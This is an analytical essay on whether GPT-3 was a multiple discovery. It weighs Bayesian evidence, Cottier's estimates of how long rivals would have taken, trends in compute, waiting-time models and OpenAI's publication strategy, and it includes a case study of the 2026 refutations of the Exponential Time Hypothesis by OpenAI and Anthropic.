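To count two results as a multiple, someone must first decide that they are the same. The encyclopedia article *Multiple Discovery* (2026) defines multiples as "independent and similar discoveries", which leaves open how similar they must be. Critics have objected that some well-known cases fit the label less well when historians examine them closely.

Ogburn and Thomas ran into this problem with their own list. They credited both Immanuel Kant (1755) and Pierre-Simon Laplace (1796) with the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud, though they admitted that Laplace had worked it out in more scientific detail. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had contributed such different things. They also paired Nikolai Lobachevsky's work on non-Euclidean geometry in 1840 with Giovanni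 Saccheri's in 1733. A stricter judge could have accepted all the dates and still cut the list considerably.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people who know the finished theory can recognise pieces of it in older work whose authors had something else in mind. Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* warns that a string of coincidences can later look like proof that a discovery was "in the air".

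The same objection applies to language models. In early 2020, one Google team was building a chatbot, Meena, and another was making large translation models with GShard. OpenAI was testing whether a model could learn a task from a few examples. Few people would have called these the same project then, but all three are now part of the history of large language models. Cottier's label "GPT-3-like" covers dense next-token models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. Meena passed that threshold before GPT-3 appeared, but nobody would say its developers had discovered what GPT-3 could do.

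Whether the early scaling laws count as a multiple discovery also depends on how the discovery is described. Three groups found the power-law pattern, but only OpenAI had a rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text.

### How much each kind of evidence should count

Bayes' rule offers a way to compare pieces of evidence. Take two hypotheses about GPT-3's rivals:

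- **Ready anyway:** they would have built similar models within a few years without OpenAI's example.
- **Set going:** they would not have done so without it.

The updated odds between the two hypotheses equal the starting odds times the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis, divided by its probability under the second. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the starting odds are even.

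Rival labs published large models after May 2020. This was very likely whether they were ready to do so anyway (say 95%) or GPT-3 prompted them (say 90%). The ratio of these probabilities is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability that the labs were ready anyway from 50% to only 51%.

If one published paper could prompt a lab to build a model, it could prompt fifteen others to do the same, so the sixteen later models together are only slightly stronger evidence than one of them. Repeating the calculation for each model would raise the probability to 70%, but only by wrongly treating the models as separate pieces of evidence.

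A rival project that began before the GPT-3 paper is much more informative. Suppose the chance of finding one is 70% if the rivals were ready anyway and 20% if they needed the example. The ratio is then 3.5, and the probability rises to

3.5 / (3.5 + 1) = 78%.

The result depends heavily on those guesses. Irving's testimony that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before the paper is evidence of this kind, but a small early project might have stayed small. If such a project had a 50% chance of existing even at a lab that needed OpenAI's example, the probability would rise only to 58%. The result also depends on the starting probability, since a sceptic who began at 20% would end at 47% with the original figures.

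Two early projects would raise a 50% prior to 92% if they were independent evidence, but the projects in this history were often connected. Researchers who had worked on Baidu's scaling study later worked at Google and Nvidia, and Irving had come to DeepMind from OpenAI. A second project that grew from the same source as the first should count for less.

By the same figures, finding no early project should count against "ready anyway". That outcome would have a 30% probability under this hypothesis and 80% under the other, so it would lower the probability of "ready anyway" from an even 50% to 27%. No early project at GPT-3's scale has come to light at AI21, Naver or the Chinese groups. However, DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year after training it, so the lack of a public record is weaker evidence than knowing that no project existed.

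### Two refutations in October 2026

A more recent case comes closer to a classic multiple discovery. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that every method of solving a problem called 3-SAT needs an amount of time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, one has to set yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. With n variables, trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts.

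OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The release included a computer-checked proof, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. According to Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The notation in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

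Both companies disproved the same precisely stated conjecture, so there is little dispute here that the two results are the same. The dates are also much better evidence than those of the language models. If Anthropic's date is right, its model cannot have taken the algorithm from a release that came ten days later. With the language models, no rival of OpenAI is known to have had a comparable finished result before May 2020.

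The dates still do not settle whether the two companies worked independently. OpenAI must have had its proof for some time before releasing it, and news can pass between labs through staff or rumour. Even a rumour without technical details could have helped, because people search longer for an algorithm once they have reason to think it exists. Although the search ran without human input, somebody may have chosen the problem after hearing such news. A historian would need to know what people at each company had heard about the other's work, and when they started their models on the problem, before calling the refutations a multiple discovery.

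Fortnow reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release. It helped them to know that the hypothesis was false, just as it helped the builders of OPT and Jurassic-1 to know that GPT-3 worked. The speed of the simpler proofs is therefore poor evidence of how soon the researchers would have found one on their own.

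## How much later without GPT-3?

Suppose OpenAI had built GPT-3 but had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its January 2020 paper on scaling laws, and had given no outsider access to the model. Nothing else changes, so Google would still have had Meena, anyone could still have downloaded Nvidia's Megatron-LM code, and Baidu would still have published its study of scaling. The longer another group would then have needed to build an equivalent model, the more OpenAI's publications mattered.

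Ben Cottier's best guess, in his study for Rethink Priorities, is that without GPT-3, either a model with its abilities or the scaling laws behind it would have appeared six months later. He is 90% confident that the delay would have been between 1 and 18 months. This delay is part of his case against multiple discovery.

Someone else could take the same six months as proof of overdetermination. If the result would have come only half a year later without OpenAI's papers, other causes must have been nearly enough to produce it. Both conclusions can be right, since Cottier's is about what other groups had found by May 2020 and overdetermination is about what they were going to find. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked with large language models, told Cottier that somebody else would "inevitably" have reached GPT-3's scale, but she could not say when. Google had the resources before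 OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have made such a model a priority.

### Six months from when?

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months. He uses the same number for a different quantity, how long the world would have waited for an equivalent without GPT-3.

The second use is hard to reconcile with Gopher, which DeepMind finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper and with GPT-3's example to motivate it. If the wait without GPT-3 were six months, some rival would have finished in November 2020 without that example, earlier than any rival is known to have finished with it. Six months could still be right if rediscovering the scaling laws is enough, which is much easier than training the model.

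It makes more sense to treat the six months as a delay to Gopher, which DeepMind would then have finished in about June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. With Cottier's interval of 1 to 18 months, the finish date would fall between January 2021 and June 2022.

### Size and compute before GPT-3

Judging how early GPT-3 came requires knowing how fast language models were already growing. Brown and colleagues list the largest transformers of the two years before GPT-3, and the table shows the last three.

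| Model | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron (Nvidia) | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5% |
| T5-11B (Google) | 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | 11% |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 10% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 100% |

The compute figures for Megatron and Turing-NLG are rough. They are based on the assumption that both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, which is probably too high.

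GPT-3 was about ten times as large as these models and used about ten times as much compute. But Meena had already used 36% of GPT-3's compute, so GPT-3 used only 2.8 times as much as the previous record. In the trend that Cottier relies on most, compute for language models grew by a factor of about 6.3 a year. At that rate, a training run with 2.8 times Meena's compute would have been expected in August 2020, about seven months after Google announced Meena and three months after GPT-3 came out.

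The trend in model size suggests that GPT-3 had a longer lead. At the pace set by Megatron and Turing-NLG, the largest dense model would have reached 175 billion parameters in mid-2021. Both estimates are weak, since this one rests on two models and the shorter one on a single chatbot with an unusually long training run.

### How Cottier reached eleven months

Cottier asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, given what they knew just before its release. He used three methods and averaged the results.

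The first method extends trends in training compute until they reach GPT-3's level. Cottier took five trend lines from a chart by Epoch, a research group that tracks such figures, and gave most weight to the lines for language models.

| Trend line | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | 17 | 40% |
| Language models, recent years only | 9 | 20% |
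| All fields, whole deep-learning era | 33 | 20% |
| All fields, recent years only | 75 | 10% |
| Exceptionally large models | 22 | 10% |

The weighted average is 25 months. The 75-month line contributes almost a third of that, though Cottier considers the data behind it very noisy. Without that line, the average falls to 19 months. A bigger problem is that most of these lines describe average projects, while GPT-3 was the most expensive of its time, so Cottier gave the method a weight of only 30%.

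His second method allows for projects that use far more compute than the trend. Meena had used about 11 times as much compute as the trend for language models, and a translation network from 2014 about 18 times as much. Cottier therefore estimated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. He got late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, and gave this estimate a weight of 50%.

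He chose the factor of ten by eye, and the result depends heavily on it. The trend line takes 15 months to rise tenfold, so a factor of five would put GPT-3 six or seven months early, and a factor of 20 would put it two or three months late. He also set aside a 2016 Google translation system that was about 350 times above the line, because he considered it too unusual to shape expectations. Google had built all three of these outliers, so it had a history of greatly exceeding the trend.

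Cottier's third method relied on a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. The researcher thought that without GPT-3, other labs would probably have moved towards scale about a year later. Cottier gave this estimate a weight of 20% because it was one person's offhand remark. The remark was also about GPT-3's influence, which is a slightly different question from when people expected such a model.

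Together the three methods give

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months,

or about 11, with a stated 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. That interval is too narrow. It excludes two of the three estimates that went into it, the 2 and the 25. Cottier took one standard deviation, 10 months, as the 90% margin for each method, but with normally distributed errors the margin would be about 16 months. As he acknowledges, the interval also ignores the fact that the first two methods use the same data.

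He then used his judgement to lower the estimate from 11 months to six. Turc had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and he thought the trend lines missed some of the growing interest in language models since 2018. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google were planning at the time. The six-month estimate is therefore an informed guess that started from a calculation.

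### If rivals arrive at random

A simple model shows what a six-month wait would imply. Suppose that rival groups reach GPT-3's level at random, at a constant rate, and that the average wait for the first one is m months. The chance that nobody has done it after t months is

e^(−t/m).

With an average wait of six months, the chance that no rival appears within 18 months is e^(−3), or about 5%. This agrees with the upper end of Cottier's interval. If his six-month figure is a median instead of an average, the chance rises to 12.5%.

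The first rival could arrive soon even if no particular lab was close. If six labs each had an average wait of three years, the first would succeed after six months on average. Each lab would have only a 39% chance of succeeding within 18 months, but the chance that at least one did would be 95%. With one lab removed, that chance would still be 92%, so the outcome would be overdetermined.

This result depends on the labs making up their minds separately. Real labs read the same papers, hire one another's staff and hear the same sceptics. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of the whole field warming to large models, in which case each lab has a 70% chance of building one within 18 months. Otherwise the field stays doubtful and each lab has an 8% chance. Any single lab's chance is still 39%, but the chance that nobody succeeds is now

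0.5 × 0.3^6 + 0.5 × 0.92^6 = 30%,

six times as high as before. Doubling the number of labs to twelve would only reduce it to 18%, whereas with independent labs it would fall to a quarter of one per cent. A long list of capable rivals is much less reassuring if they all share the same doubts.

Labs can also imitate one another, which would bunch their models together. In the version with six independent labs, the last one would finish after 88 months on average, but twelve models that Cottier calls GPT-3-like appeared within 27 months of the GPT-3 paper. Either the labs were responding to a common example, or something else, such as falling costs, was making the project more attractive to all of them at once.

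### The months when GPT-3 was secret

OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper for months, so for a time the world outside the lab was in the situation imagined here. For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI labs share their work, Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI, given the pseudonym Cameron. Cameron said GPT-3 had "existed for a long time before the paper came out". The staff were thinking about artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as wide-ranging as a person's, and some people feared that progress towards it would outrun research on making it safe. Cameron also described the strain of waiting when a rival might publish first.

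Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. He thinks testing the model and writing the paper would have taken about three months, which leaves a deliberate delay of about four. Shevlane, writing in February 2022, put the training around two years earlier, which points to early 2020 instead. If Cottier is right, OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in the month Geoffrey Irving left for DeepMind.

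No rival published an equivalent in those seven months. The chance of that is 31% if the average wait is six months, 56% if it is a year and 75% if it is two years. This is mild evidence for a longer wait than Cottier's, but it may be misleading, because a rival could also have been holding back a model, as DeepMind later did with Gopher for a year.

OpenAI's scaling-law paper was public for the last four of these months. Cottier thought a lab that already had a model of GPT-2's size might just have had time to read it, build something like GPT-3 and publish by May. He later considered that schedule too tight, since Meta needed four months just to get from a trained model to a published paper. He also worried that a lab might have been about to publish when GPT-3 appeared, then held its result back to add something new. He thought this unlikely because no such paper came out within six months,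 but DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, which shows that a lab could wait longer than that.

When OpenAI did publish, it tried not to attract attention. According to Cameron, the staff deliberately wrote "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs, and the company put out no blog post about it. Interest took off only in July 2020, after OpenAI had let early customers try the model. By Shevlane's count, tweets mentioning GPT-3 rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular showed the model writing working code.

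Cottier ranks this publicity as the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models. If so, part of the effect he attributes to publication came from the product. If OpenAI had released the paper but never opened the model to customers, some rivals might have started later than they did.

### What OpenAI was willing to risk

Cottier believes GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend so much on computing, especially compared with Google. Gwern Branwen made a stronger version of this argument in 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

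Branwen gave a different reason for each lab. He thought Google Brain was too practical, and built huge mixture-of-experts models like GShard mostly because they might be useful in Google Translate. He thought DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by inventing the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain piece by piece. This fits Demis Hassabis's doubts about language. OpenAI had no patron as rich as Google and could not beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it lost little by betting on scale. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen noted that no other published dense model had even passed Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters.

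Connor Leahy of EleutherAI similarly told Shevlane that before GPT-3, people had widely considered scaling "a very silly thing to do", beneath real researchers. He thought this attitude had usefully slowed the field, and he blamed OpenAI for ending it.

Branwen also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued that the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible. Wiener said that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way" towards it. OpenAI likewise showed its rivals that a model like GPT-3 was possible, even though it kept GPT-3's parameters and training software to itself.

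DeepMind's history is partial evidence against Branwen's argument. The lab started training Gopher within weeks of his October 2020 note, and Irving's testimony suggests that some people there had been convinced of the value of scale since 2019. But Branwen's argument is about what labs would have done without an example, and by November 2020 DeepMind had GPT-3 as an example.

The better reply is that rivals would soon have needed little courage, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance halves every 16 months, according to an estimate Branwen himself cites. To match GPT-3 on Meena's budget, Google needed the cost to fall by a factor of 2.8, which takes about 24 months at this rate. Counting from Meena's training run, Google would have reached that point in December 2021, even if it had never spent more on a single model than it already had. In the waiting-time model, if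 the rate of arrivals doubled whenever the cost halved, the chance of no rival within 18 months would drop from 5% to about 1%.

Falling costs alone would have been too slow for most other labs. Microsoft would have had to wait until about August 2024 to match GPT-3 for what it had spent on Turing-NLG. To match it sooner, Microsoft had to raise its budget, and to do that it needed a reason to think the money would be well spent.

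Without GPT-3, steady progress might still have given other labs a reason to scale up. Cottier's unnamed researcher recalled that other groups were training larger models every few months and getting better results, although it was not obvious to everyone that scale was the main cause. Shevlane reports that by the end of 2019, AI21, Hugging Face, Salesforce and several university groups had also trained models like GPT-2. These groups had some of the necessary experience, but they were following OpenAI even then. AI21 even matched OpenAI's schedule for releasing GPT-2, although it did not share OpenAI's worries about misuse. GPT-3 was also a far bigger commitment than GPT-2, because it needed more than 100 times as much compute.

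The steady gains also did not convince everybody who was paying attention. Even Branwen had thought that the results of Meena, Megatron, T5 and Turing-NLG pointed to diminishing returns. An executive at Google or Microsoft could have looked at the same models in early 2020 and reasonably decided to wait.

Cameron estimated that computing costs would hold back GPT-3's imitators for "a year, at best". That estimate assumed other labs had OpenAI's example to follow. Without it, they would also have had to decide that the attempt was worthwhile. DeepMind and Google were the most likely to do so, because DeepMind had an early project and Google had already paid for Meena. A wait of about a year from May 2020 therefore seems more plausible than six months. It could have stretched to two years if doubts about scale had persisted at both companies, which had the same owner and used the same kind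 of chips.
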